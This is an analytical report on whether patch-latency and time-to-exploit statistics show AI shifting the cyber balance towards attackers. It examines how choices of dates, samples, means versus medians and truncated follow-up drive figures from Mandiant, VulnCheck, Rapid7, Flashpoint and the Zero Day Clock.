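# Patch latency data as evidence on whether AI shifts the balance between cyber attack and defence

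## What patch latency is and why it is used as evidence about AI

Patch latency is the time it takes to install a fix for a software flaw on the machines that need it, measured from either the disclosure of the flaw or the release of the fix. Until the fix is installed, a machine stays open to anyone who knows how to use the flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, trace research on such intervals back to 2000, when Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh proposed a life-cycle model for flaws and applied it to three cases.

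More recently, government agencies and security firms have also compared patch latency with the time to exploit, which runs from a flaw's disclosure (or its fix) to the first known attack using it. Some of them conclude that AI is shifting the balance towards attackers. The comparison depends on which of a flaw's many dates are used.

### One flaw and its dates

Suppose that a company sells file-transfer software and that 10,000 servers run it. The calendar below is fictional.

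| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | An outside researcher discovers a flaw |
| 9 March | The researcher reports it to the maker |
| 14 April | The maker releases a fix |
| 16 April | The CVE record appears |
| 21 April | Someone posts exploit code |
| 24 April | First attack on a real server |
| 4 May | A catalogue of exploited flaws lists it |
| 14 May | Half of the servers run the fix |
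| 11 October | 95% of the servers run the fix |

Fixes usually come before disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix came first in about 86% of the flaws it traced, and disclosure came first in about 6%. In practice, though, the dates are less clear-cut. In one of the paper's examples, a flaw in the mail server Apache James, the fix reached a software repository on 19 October 2017, the project announced it late that evening, and the release appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub the next morning.

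A CVE is an entry in the public list of disclosed software vulnerabilities, and each entry has a standard identifier. Authorised organisations, often the software makers, assign the identifiers and write the records. A flaw can become publicly known before its record is published. The CVE Program's *Terminology* calls a CVE "reserved but public" when other public sources already cite its identifier but the record still lacks details. In the example, anyone who read the maker's release notes on 14 April knew about the flaw two days before anyone who waited for the CVE.

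Exploit code, a program that makes use of a flaw, is published on 21 April. Exploitation in the wild, the use of the flaw against real systems without their owners' permission, begins on 24 April. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguishes between these two events in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of CVEs that attackers have used. The security firm VulnCheck keeps the other main catalogue of this kind. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw qualifies for the KEV catalogue if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, even against a honeypot (a decoy machine that records what attackers do), but not scanning, security research or the publication of exploit code.

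A flaw's listing date in a catalogue is the day the maintainers added it, which may be long after the first attack. For example, CISA's catalogue listed 287 flaws on its first day, 3 November 2021, which is very unlikely to be the day attacks on all of them began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws from open sources. Of these dates, 2,401 were catalogue listing dates, and only 875 came from direct observation by honeypots and similar sensors.

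From the one calendar, an analyst can derive all of the following.

| Loose name | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | CVE record to exploit code | 5 |
| Time to exploit | CVE record to first attack | 8 |
| Time to exploit | Fix to first attack | 10 |
| Time to exploit | CVE record to catalogue listing | 18 |
| Time to exploit | Discovery to first attack | 53 |
| Time to patch | CVE record to fix | −2 |
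| Time to patch | Fix to installation on half of servers | 30 |
| Time to patch | Report to fix | 36 |
| Time to patch | Discovery to fix | 43 |
| Time to patch | Fix to installation on 95% of servers | 180 |

Several of these are in use. The Zero Day Clock, a website that charts the decline in time to exploit, counts from the flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database, which mirrors the CVE list, to the earliest exploit it can find. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes that end point as the first public exploit artefact, which would give five days in this example. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy start their "time to exploit" at the earliest sign that anyone knew of the flaw, which gives 53 days. Their "time to patch", which would be clearer as "vendor fix time", runs from report to fix and is 36 days here. Deployment time runs from the release of the fix to its installation. It differs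 between servers, so each flaw has a curve of deployment times, and the 30-day and 180-day figures are two points on that curve.

Two correct calculations can give opposite results, depending on which intervals or dates they compare. Attackers are ahead by almost six months if the five days are compared with the 180, but defenders are ahead by 20 days if the catalogue listing is compared with the release of the fix.

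The terms zero-day and n-day are ambiguous in the same way. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before its disclosure or before a fix exists, and an n-day is one they first use afterwards. By any definition, the invented flaw is an n-day, but it would have been a zero-day had attackers used it on 7 April. Had they first used it on 15 April, between the fix and the CVE record, the label would depend on the definition. Under the glossary in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a zero-day becomes an n-day once the vendor issues a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reserves "zero-day" for flaws that attackers were already exploiting at public disclosure, which for this flaw could mean the publication of the CVE record.

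The Zero Day Clock counts a flaw as a zero-day whenever the exploit predates disclosure. If someone had only posted exploit code on 15 April, the flaw would have counted as a zero-day even though nobody had attacked anything yet. Confusing the publication of exploit code with an attack can change the figures substantially. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement were actually publication dates from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. After they reclassified those entries, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86.

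### Why a fix also informs attackers

Until 14 April, only the researcher and the maker know about the flaw. Releasing the fix ends that secrecy even if the release notes reveal nothing. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the changed code shows where the maker added, for example, a missing check on the length of a file name. The attacker then works out what input the old version would mishandle, writes a program to send it, and tests that program on a private copy of the unpatched software. Chauvin writes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that users who do not apply the patch at once become vulnerable.

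Disclosing a software flaw measurably increases attacks that use it. In data from 11 million computers, Bilge and Dumitraş, whose work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy review, identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Makers release fixes anyway, because withholding one leaves every customer open to whoever finds the flaw next. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives three conditions under which the established practice of telling the maker about a flaw before the public protects defenders. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must patch it before someone else rediscovers it, and turning the patch into a working exploit must take long enough for most systems to update. AI most directly affects the third condition. The paper puts the time from patch to exploit at hours, down from days or weeks.

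The second condition may be weakening too. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents, working from only a rough idea of what a flaw concerned, found it before the public patch. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed may give less protection than it used to.

### What a shift in the balance would look like

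The offence-defence balance, an idea from the study of war, is how much attackers gain, relative to defenders, from the same technology or spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) defines it through a function, E[S] = F(A, D), which gives the success S that an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. One of the paper's two measures is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a given level of success, so a higher ratio means that attack is easier.

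Suppose an attacker must spend $3 million to achieve a given level of success against a defender who spends $1 million. The ratio of defence spending to attack spending is one third. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $1.5 million and changes nothing else, the ratio doubles and the balance shifts towards offence. If AI also makes the defender's $1 million more effective, so that the attacker again needs $3 million, the balance is unchanged, even if both sides now work much faster.

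Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that assessing the offence-defence balance requires counting an operation's value as well as its cost to each side. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that people use the term for expense, damage, coercive power and the stability of relations between states, and doubts that any single definition could cover them all. Lohn thinks the useful question is whether AI shifts the balance, regardless of which side it favours today. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, add that the theory assumes defenders invest more as threats grow, but many do not. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

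Evidence that the balance has shifted towards attackers would have to show that, for comparable effort on each side, attackers now compromise more systems or do more damage than they used to. Dates alone cannot show this. The closest measure latency data can provide is exposure, the number of systems still unpatched once attackers have a working exploit.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 servers in the example have the fix by 24 April, leaving 8,000 open to the first attack. If AI brings the attack forward a week, to 17 April, when only 1,000 servers have the fix, attackers have 9,000 targets. But if administrators also have AI and have updated 6,000 servers by 17 April, attackers have 4,000 targets, half the original number. In both cases the time from fix to attack has dropped from ten days to three. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) makes a similar point using a mathematical model of flaws and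 attackers. In the model, security depends on the relative time scales of attack, discovery and patching, and a higher exploit rate does not always produce more exploits.

### The inference under test

Official bodies have accepted at least part of the argument that AI favours attackers. In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further, though it expected AI to help defenders too. CISA (2026) gave a similar warning on 10 June, when it issued a new patching directive to US federal agencies. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws and quotes CISA's Chris Butera: "Defenders cannot afford to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited".

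Vijay Bolina, a security executive who supports the Zero Day Clock, says in its *The Signatories* that defence works by imposing costs on attackers and that AI is about to reduce those costs to zero.

In the strongest version of the argument, attacks now arrive within days of disclosure, and often before it, while organisations install fixes about as slowly as ever because they must test updates, schedule downtime and keep old equipment running. The security firm Mandiant put the average time to exploit at five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. *Certifying Ghosts* reproduces figures from the Zero Day Clock, whose mean fell from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in 2026, although the 2026 data are incomplete.

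A shortage of skilled labour has held attackers back. Chauvin notes that about 4,000 flaws received a "critical" rating in 2025, while CISA added only about 240 to its catalogue of known exploited flaws, and attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time. AI supplies the missing labour. It therefore favours attackers, who will use more flaws, and use them sooner, against systems that are no better patched than before.

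For that conclusion to follow, five things must be true.

1. Attacks really do come sooner. The decline must survive a consistent choice of dates, and analysts must have watched recent flaws for as long as older ones.
2. Deployment has not sped up to match, on the systems that attackers want to reach. Vendor fix times cannot settle this, since, as Mosk points out, they do not show whether users installed anything.
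3. AI caused the change, or enough of it to matter. The Zero Day Clock's mean had already dropped below a year in 2021, whereas Chauvin calls AI exploit writing "nascent" even at the start of 2026, so AI can hardly explain the early part of the decline.
4. Earlier attacks succeed more often or do more harm. If attackers only reach the same victims a week sooner, little has changed.
5. Defenders do not gain as much or more from AI elsewhere, above all by finding and fixing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used.

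The figures can be read in two other ways. First, they may partly reflect how people collect and date the records. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, suspects this of the clock itself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern about counts of attacks, which can rise because detection has improved. Second, AI may help defenders more in the end. Chauvin expects this to happen in the discovery of flaws, after a rough 2026 and 2027.

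## Measuring how soon attackers use a disclosed flaw

Public records are reasonably good on when a flaw became known or its fix came out, but poor on when attackers first used it, so most analysts combine at least two sets of records. Much of the disagreement between the published series comes from differences in the flaws they cover and the dates they use.

### The records and the dates they hold

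Six kinds of record are in common use. The sizes below are as of 11 March 2026 and come from Jericho, who works on the security firm Flashpoint's commercial vulnerability database.

| Record | Exploited flaws | Dates it holds | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List and US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | – | Publication of the record | Actual disclosure, first attack |
| CISA's catalogue | 1,536 | Listing, deadline for federal agencies | First attack, flaws without a CVE or a remedy |
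| VulnCheck's catalogue | 4,621 | CVE publication, earliest evidence of exploitation | Actual disclosure (in the free version), attacks that nobody reported |
| Flashpoint's database | 6,810 | Eight dates, including disclosure, exploit code and first known exploitation | Foreign-language sources |
| Honeypots | Varies | First attack on the decoy | Targeted attacks, software the operator does not run |
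| Incident-response files | Varies | First known access to a victim | Break-ins older than the victim's logs |

The CVE List and the NVD have no field for the day a flaw became public, and a flaw's record can appear much later than that day. Jericho's extreme example is CVE-1999-0145, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983. A late record makes attackers look faster than they were. In the file-transfer example, the first attack came on 24 April, ten days after the fix. If the CVE record had appeared on 4 May instead of 16 April, anyone calculating from CVE dates would get −10 days and classify the flaw as a zero-day.

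CISA's catalogue has the opposite bias because it gives only the date a flaw was listed, not when attacks began, though Jericho notes that CISA must know the latter for some entries. *ThreatLens* (2026), which describes a system for ranking flaws by urgency, found a median of 639 days between a flaw's publication and its listing. Some of that delay must come from the backlog of older flaws listed on the catalogue's first day. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) adds that the catalogue covers only publicly confirmed exploitation, so it may miss targeted attacks.

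VulnCheck's catalogue is three times as large and includes the earliest published evidence of exploitation, whatever its source. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 79 sources that were first to report an attack on at least one of the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026. CISA was first for 19 flaws, while Patchstack, a firm that assigns CVEs to flaws in WordPress plugins, was first for 70. Garrity links the sharp growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to such plugins, because Patchstack and two similar organisations had begun assigning large numbers of CVEs to flaws in them. New reporters can therefore change the mix of flaws in a catalogue, and with it the average delay, even if attackers behave as before. The catalogue also contains errors. Jericho audited part of it and found dozens of entries that did not belong there, probably because of automated collection.

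Flashpoint's total is larger partly because it has researched old attacks more and includes over 800 exploited flaws that have no CVE, which CVE-based series can't include. Jericho concedes that Flashpoint is weak on foreign sources, especially Chinese ones, and that it has sometimes dated an exploit, then found years later that it had appeared earlier on a Chinese blog. Sources can also date exploits very differently. For 2024, Flashpoint counts 89 zero-days and the Zero Day Clock counts 320.

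Honeypots give exact attack dates for a small number of flaws. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A decoy attracts attacks only on the software its operator chose to run, and an intruder targeting a particular ministry has no reason to attack it.

Investigators of break-ins do find targeted attacks, but often too late to date them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, describes cases in which intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets them return, had been inside for 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, and some intruders wipe the logs or alter the dates on files. The earliest attack that investigators can prove is then later than the actual first attack, which makes attackers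 look slower than they were.

The evidence is even thinner for older attacks, so the early years of any long series are its least reliable part. Makers of intrusion-detection systems at first wrote signatures for individual CVEs, but they soon moved to general ones, which catch more variants of an attack. According to Jericho, this left more than 15 years of attack data that someone would have to match to specific flaws afterwards.

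Exploit code is easier to date than an attack, but its publication date is a poor guide to when attacks begin. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) lists nine flaws from 2018 and 2019 that attackers appear to have used within two days of the publication of exploit code or a demonstration. In 2023, researchers published demonstrations for a flaw in Fortinet's FortiOS within two days of its disclosure, but the first known attack came four months later, according to Pernet's *Threat Actors Are Exploiting Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. The flaw was hard to exploit reliably. Of the flaws from 2023 with at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

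### Mandiant's mean

The most widely quoted series comes from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google.

| Period | Mean time to exploit (days) | Flaws in sample | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 | – | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 | – | – |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | – | – |

Pernet gives the means up to 2023, and Kutscher (2026) gives the 2025 estimate in *M-Trends 2026*. The 2024 figure is less well documented. It appears in *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a personal web page that credits it to Mandiant.

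Mandiant counts the time to exploitation from the release of the fix. Metrick and colleagues used that date in the 2018–19 analysis, Pernet reports the same definition for 2023, and Kutscher explains −7 days as exploitation before a patch exists. Rigby, in *Time-To-Exploit*, says the count starts at public disclosure, which conflicts with these accounts. The choice of start date matters because the figures are so close to zero. In the 2018–19 sample, fixes came out about nine days after disclosure on average, so counting from disclosure would have raised the mean by about that much.

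Mandiant's samples included zero-days from the beginning. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was available, excluding flaws in products past the end of their supported life. It is slightly less certain that the 63-day mean included zero-days, because Metrick and colleagues charted the delays without giving an average. Mandiant's later definition of time-to-exploit, which covers exploitation before or after a patch, suggests that it did.

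If 58% of the flaws in 2018–19 were zero-days, the median flaw was already under attack before its patch then, and only the mean has since crossed zero. The series is often misread as describing the typical flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* treats the figures as medians and takes the negative ones to mean that the median flaw is now under attack before its patch. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) infers from the 63-day mean that defenders in 2018 had about two months to install a fix. For most flaws in Mandiant's sample they had no time, and for most of the others they had less than a month.

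Mandiant also changed which flaws it counted. The 2018–19 sample included flaws that either received a CVE or were attacked in that period. It could therefore include CVE-2010-1871, which attackers are first known to have used in 2019, many years after the fix. The samples for 2021–22 and 2023 contain only flaws disclosed in those years, so they cannot include such long delays. In a sample of 60, one flaw first attacked eight years after its fix adds 49 days to the mean. Unless Mandiant discarded such outliers, a few old flaws could account for most of the 63 days.

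A fairer test of attackers' speed excludes zero-days and compares how soon attackers used the remaining flaws. Of the 60 flaws studied by Metrick and colleagues, 42% were first attacked after the fix (the n-days), including 12% within the first week and another 15% within the first month. Recalculated as shares of the n-days alone, these early figures can be compared with Pernet's for 2023.

| N-days attacked within | 2018–19 (about 25 flaws) | 2023 (41 flaws) |
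|---|---|---|
| One week of the fix | 29% | 29% |
| One month of the fix | 64% | 56% |

On these numbers, attackers were no quicker in the first month in 2023 than five years earlier, even though the mean delay had fallen by 58 days. The samples are small enough that a few flaws either way would change the percentages. The larger change was among the slow cases. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* reports that in earlier years attackers took more than six months to use at least a quarter of the flaws, compared with only two of the 41 n-days in 2023. However, Mandiant published the 2023 analysis in October 2024, so it could not include delays of more than 22 months.

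The dates are also uncertain. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that Mandiant's analysts call their figures conservative because organisations rarely publish the date of first exploitation, or give only the month or quarter. CPO Magazine adds that some dates are estimates. A two-week error would hardly affect a mean of 63 days, but errors of that size in the same direction for many flaws could make a mean of −7 days positive.

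### How a mean turns negative without faster attackers

A mean that combines zero-days and n-days depends on how many there are of each. Let *p* be the share of zero-days, *n* the average number of days from fix to attack for n-days, and *z* the average number of days from attack to fix for zero-days. Then

mean = (1 − *p*) × *n* − *p* × *z*

Suppose that attackers always use n-days 20 days after the fix and zero-days 20 days before it.

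| Share of zero-days | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 | +4 days |
| 50% | 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 | 0 days |
| 60% | 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 20 | −4 days |

The mean falls by eight days, to below zero, but someone who has to install a fix for an n-day still has 20 days to do it.

A higher share of zero-days may be bad news in itself, because installing fixes promptly does nothing against an attack that comes before the fix. But the share can also rise because zero-days are detected more often. According to Pernet, Mandiant's researchers attributed the higher share in 2023 to greater use and better detection of zero-days, not to a decline in n-day attacks. The number of zero-days has not kept climbing either. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 among the flaws disclosed in 2025, compared with Mandiant's 97 for 2023, and says the annual total has stayed between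 60 and 100 for five years.

The zero-day term also depends as much on defenders as on attackers. If attackers start using a flaw on 1 June and the maker releases a fix on 11 June, the time to exploit is −10 days. If the maker takes until 25 June, it is −24 days, although the attackers did nothing differently. Better forensic work also makes the figure more negative when it uncovers an earlier first attack.

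Attacks that began long before disclosure can lower the mean a great deal. Bilge and Dumitraş identified 18 zero-days that had been under attack for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 30 months at the longest. In a sample of 138 flaws, the size of Mandiant's for 2023, changing one flaw from zero days to −30 months lowers the mean by almost seven days, which is more than the decline from 2024 to 2025.

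The mix of flaws does not explain everything, though. Between 2021–22 and 2023 Mandiant's zero-day share rose from 62% to 70%, and its mean fell from 32 days to 5. If only the mix had changed, the formula would have to give both means with the same *n* and *z*:

0.38 × *n* − 0.62 × *z* = 32

0.30 × *n* − 0.70 × *z* = 5

The solution is about 241 days for *n* and 96 for *z*. But attackers used 39 of the 41 n-days from 2023 within six months of the fix, and 23 of them within a month. The average delay for n-days was therefore at most about 120 days, even if the other two took as long as the publication date allows. Something else must have changed as well, most likely the number of n-days with very long delays.

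This check cannot be done for the years with negative figures because it needs the zero-day share and the two separate averages, which Kutscher's announcement does not give. Kutscher calls the fall to −7 days an acceleration, but also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Rapid7, Flashpoint and VulnCheck

Three other firms publish figures that people often cite alongside Mandiant's.

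| Series | Flaws | Interval or share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, 2026 report | High and critical severity, listed by CISA | CVE publication to listing, median | 8.5 to 5.0 days |
| Rapid7, 2022 flaws | 50 notable flaws | Disclosure to exploitation, median | 1 day |
| Flashpoint | Exploited flaws in its database | Time to exploit, average | 745 to 44 days |
| VulnCheck | Flaws added in the period | Share exploited on or before CVE publication | 23.6% (2024), 28.9% (2025), 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
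| VulnCheck | Flaws added in the period | CVE publication to listing, median | 120 days (2025) to 80 days (first half of 2026) |

The interval in Rapid7's recent series ends when CISA lists the flaw, so it depends on the agency's speed as well as the attackers'. If CISA's staff confirmed reports and updated the catalogue three days sooner, the median would fall by three days. The choice of flaws affects the median even more. *ThreatLens* found a median of 639 days for nominally the same interval, and Rapid7 could only have reached its median of five days by leaving out most of the old flaws that CISA listed years after their publication.

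*The find-fix asymmetry* reports that the mean for the same series fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days. The mean is several times the median because a few long delays pull it up, which is typical of such data. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite work by Householder and colleagues on 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, where the code took a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 to be published. Because the two measures differ so much, a writer can choose whichever is more dramatic, and comparing one firm's mean with another's median is worthless.

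Rapid7 (2023) had earlier reported a median of one day from disclosure to exploitation for 2022. The later figure of five days is weak evidence that attackers slowed down, because the 2022 figure covers 50 flaws and attacks that Rapid7 selected as especially notable, and rapid exploitation is one thing that makes a flaw notable. The 2022 figure also measures the time until an attack, whereas the later one measures the time until a catalogue entry.

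Flashpoint's series has the steepest decline, from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. An average of two years implies that the 2020 figure includes many flaws that attackers first used long after disclosure, and the two figures are comparable only if the 2025 one could also include such cases. The event that ends the measured interval also needs checking, because Jericho recalls that Flashpoint's database originally used "time to exploit" for the time until someone published exploit code. Flashpoint's 44 days for 2025 is 51 days longer than Mandiant's −7, so neither number can be treated as the definitive time to exploit for that year.

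VulnCheck's two measures appear to conflict. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, the share of flaws exploited on or before publication fell, which suggests that attackers slowed down, but the median time to listing also fell, which suggests that they sped up. Garrity concludes that they sped up, writing that flaws are reaching the catalogue much faster overall. The counts behind the two measures, in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), support a more cautious conclusion. The chart does not label the 2025 row, but its numbers reproduce VulnCheck's 29% for that year.

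| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Adding the top two rows gives the share of flaws that attackers used by the end of the first month, which hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in the first half of 2026. The median fell mainly because old flaws made up a smaller share of those added to the catalogue. Removing flaws with long delays from a list lowers its median, even though no flaw's delay has changed. Attackers may have lost interest in old flaws, or VulnCheck's sources may have reported fewer of them, and the median doesn't show which.

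Within the first month, the counts did shift from flaws exploited by the day of publication to flaws exploited soon afterwards. This would happen if attackers used published flaws faster, but also if CVE records were published earlier. If a record comes out a week sooner, an attack that would have counted as "on or before publication" can move into the next row. VulnCheck has itself been issuing more CVEs and published 34 of the 495 records.

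VulnCheck is also inconsistent about the end date. It describes the median as the time from CVE publication to listing, but says that the analysis uses the earliest evidence of exploitation, and the chart's title refers to that evidence. The two dates are the same if VulnCheck lists a flaw as soon as the evidence appears, but they can be years apart if someone finds an old report of an attack.

### Questions to put to any time-to-exploit figure

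The most useful number for judging how long defenders have to install a fix is the delay between the fix's release and the first observed attack, counted for n-days alone. Few headline figures are calculated this way, so a reader should ask the following questions before relying on one.

1. What starts the clock: disclosure, the CVE record or the fix? If it is the CVE record, how often did the flaw become public earlier?
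2. What stops it: exploit code, an observed attack or a catalogue listing?
3. Which flaws are in the sample, and did the rule for including them stay the same from year to year?
4. What share are zero-days, under which definition, and what is the result without them?
5. Is the figure a mean or a median, and did the analysts remove outliers?
6. How many of the attack dates are estimates, and could their likely error reverse the result?
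7. Did the sources of attack reports change, for example through new honeypots or a new firm covering one type of software?
8. Have the analysts watched the newest flaws for as long as the oldest?

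## Correcting for flaws that have not been followed long enough

A flaw published last month cannot yet have a recorded delay of two years. If analysts group flaws by year of publication and average the delays seen so far, the newest years will tend to have the shortest averages even if attackers behave as before. The Zero Day Clock is a good case study because it publishes its method and yearly figures.

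### How the Clock arrives at zero

Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig, created the Zero Day Clock. According to its *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, the Clock starts with CVEs numbered 2018 or later and keeps only the 1.5%, about 3,500 flaws, that appear in CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue. It counts days from when a flaw is published in the National Vulnerability Database. VulnCheck's catalogue supplies 74% of the end dates and CISA's supplies 7%. The other 19% are dates on which someone published exploit code. The Clock uses these for flaws from before 2022, when catalogue dates are scarce.

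The calculation drops delays below −180 days as probable dating errors and groups the remaining flaws by the year in their CVE identifiers. It then takes each year's median and a trimmed mean, which leaves out the longest and shortest 5% of delays. A zero-day here is any flaw exploited on or before the day of publication. These were the results in May 2026:

| CVE year | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Zero-days | Exploited flaws |
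|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 359 |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 450 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 0 | 21 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% | 44 |

An audit that month reproduced the numbers, so the arithmetic is probably right. Whether the years are comparable is a separate matter.

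The Clock also extrapolates to a time to exploit of one minute by 2028, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*. Strike's *1 minute* reports that the venture capital firm a16z expected one minute in 2027, that the figure is disputed, and that the Clock has since revised its method.

According to an earlier version of the Zero Day Clock site, the forecast of a one-minute median in 2028 comes from an exponential curve fitted to the yearly medians. But *Certifying Ghosts* cites an exponential fit to the same medians that only falls to one day by 2028. To fall from 771 days in 2018 to one minute in 2028, the median would have to halve every six months. At that rate, it would have been about 12 days in 2021, when the Clock's figure was 68. The catalogues also record the day of an attack but not the hour, so they could not distinguish a median of one minute from one of several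 hours.

### What short follow-up does to a median

Right truncation is the loss of late events from a dataset because recent cases have not been followed for long enough. Early in an outbreak, for example, people with long incubation periods have not fallen ill yet, so the average incubation period among known patients is too short. Similarly, a flaw published in January 2026 that attackers first use in 2029 belongs in the Clock's 2026 row but will be missing from it until 2029.

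Long delays between a flaw's disclosure and its first recorded exploitation are common in the available records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded dates on which a catalogue had added a large batch, and found 2,389 flaws whose first recorded exploitation came after disclosure. The median delay was 298 days, and a quarter of the delays exceeded 1,317 days. Many of the exploitation dates are the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw, so the true delays are shorter. Still, a flaw disclosed after March 2023 could not have shown a delay of 1,317 days when they took their measurements in November 2026.

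Suppose attackers' behaviour never changes. Of the flaws they ever exploit, they exploit 30% by the day of disclosure and the rest after an exponentially distributed delay averaging 500 days. *T* days after disclosure, they have exploited a share 1 − e^(−*T*/500) of the rest. An analyst who looks at flaws of different ages, counting the delay for zero-days as zero, gets the following results.

| Follow-up | Observed median (days) | Observed mean (days) | Observed zero-day share |
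|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 167 | 344 | 30% |
| 2 years | 93 | 179 | 36% |
| 1 year | 23 | 88 | 45% |
| 180 days | 0 | 35 | 59% |

In the last row, out of every 1,000 flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, they exploit 300 by disclosure day. Within 180 days they exploit another 212, about 30% of the remaining 700. The dataset then contains 512 flaws, and the median is zero because more than half of them are zero-days.

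From top to bottom, the table appears to show time to exploit falling sharply and zero-days doubling. The Zero Day Clock site warns that incomplete follow-up biases its figures downwards, but it applies this warning only to 2025 and 2026. In the example, the median is already 44% too low after two years.

### Whether truncation can make a mean negative

The Clock's mean for 2026 has since fallen below zero. IT Brief New Zealand (2026) dates the negative reading to 23 July. In August, *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) gave the mean as −23 hours and addressed the objection that the data are incomplete. Gerlach accepts that short follow-up biases recent figures downwards but argues that it can only pull them towards zero, because a negative mean requires attacks that happened before disclosure. On this argument, the size of the figure may change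 as more data for 2026 come in, but it will stay negative.

This is wrong, because the mean combines negative delays with positive ones and truncation removes only the positive ones. Suppose that the zero-days in the example come 20 days before disclosure on average. After 30 days, attackers have reached only 6% of the remaining flaws, with an average delay of 15 days. For every 1,000 flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, the dataset contains 300 zero-days and 41 others:

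(300 × (−20) + 41 × 15) / 341 ≈ −16 days

The mean for the same flaws stays negative for roughly the first 14 weeks of follow-up, then rises to +79 days after a year and +344 days with complete follow-up. Gerlach is right that attackers must have exploited some flaws before disclosure, but they were already doing so in 2018.

Gerlach also points out, correctly, that the Clock trims its mean, so a few extreme zero-days can't make it negative. But trimming can't restore long delays missing from the sample. In the example, 88% of the flaws observed after 30 days are zero-days, and the mean would stay negative after trimming.

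However, the mean for 2026 fell from 2.4 days in May to −23 hours in August. If attackers' behaviour were steady, it should have risen during the year as slower attacks came in. The May figure is based on only 44 flaws, so a few early attacks could explain the fall. So could a change of method or a real change in attackers' behaviour.

### What truncation leaves unexplained

Truncation cannot explain the whole decline. By May 2026, the flaws from 2023 had been public for about three years. With that much follow-up, the example gives a median of about 130 days, but the Clock's median for 2023 is 5.3 days.

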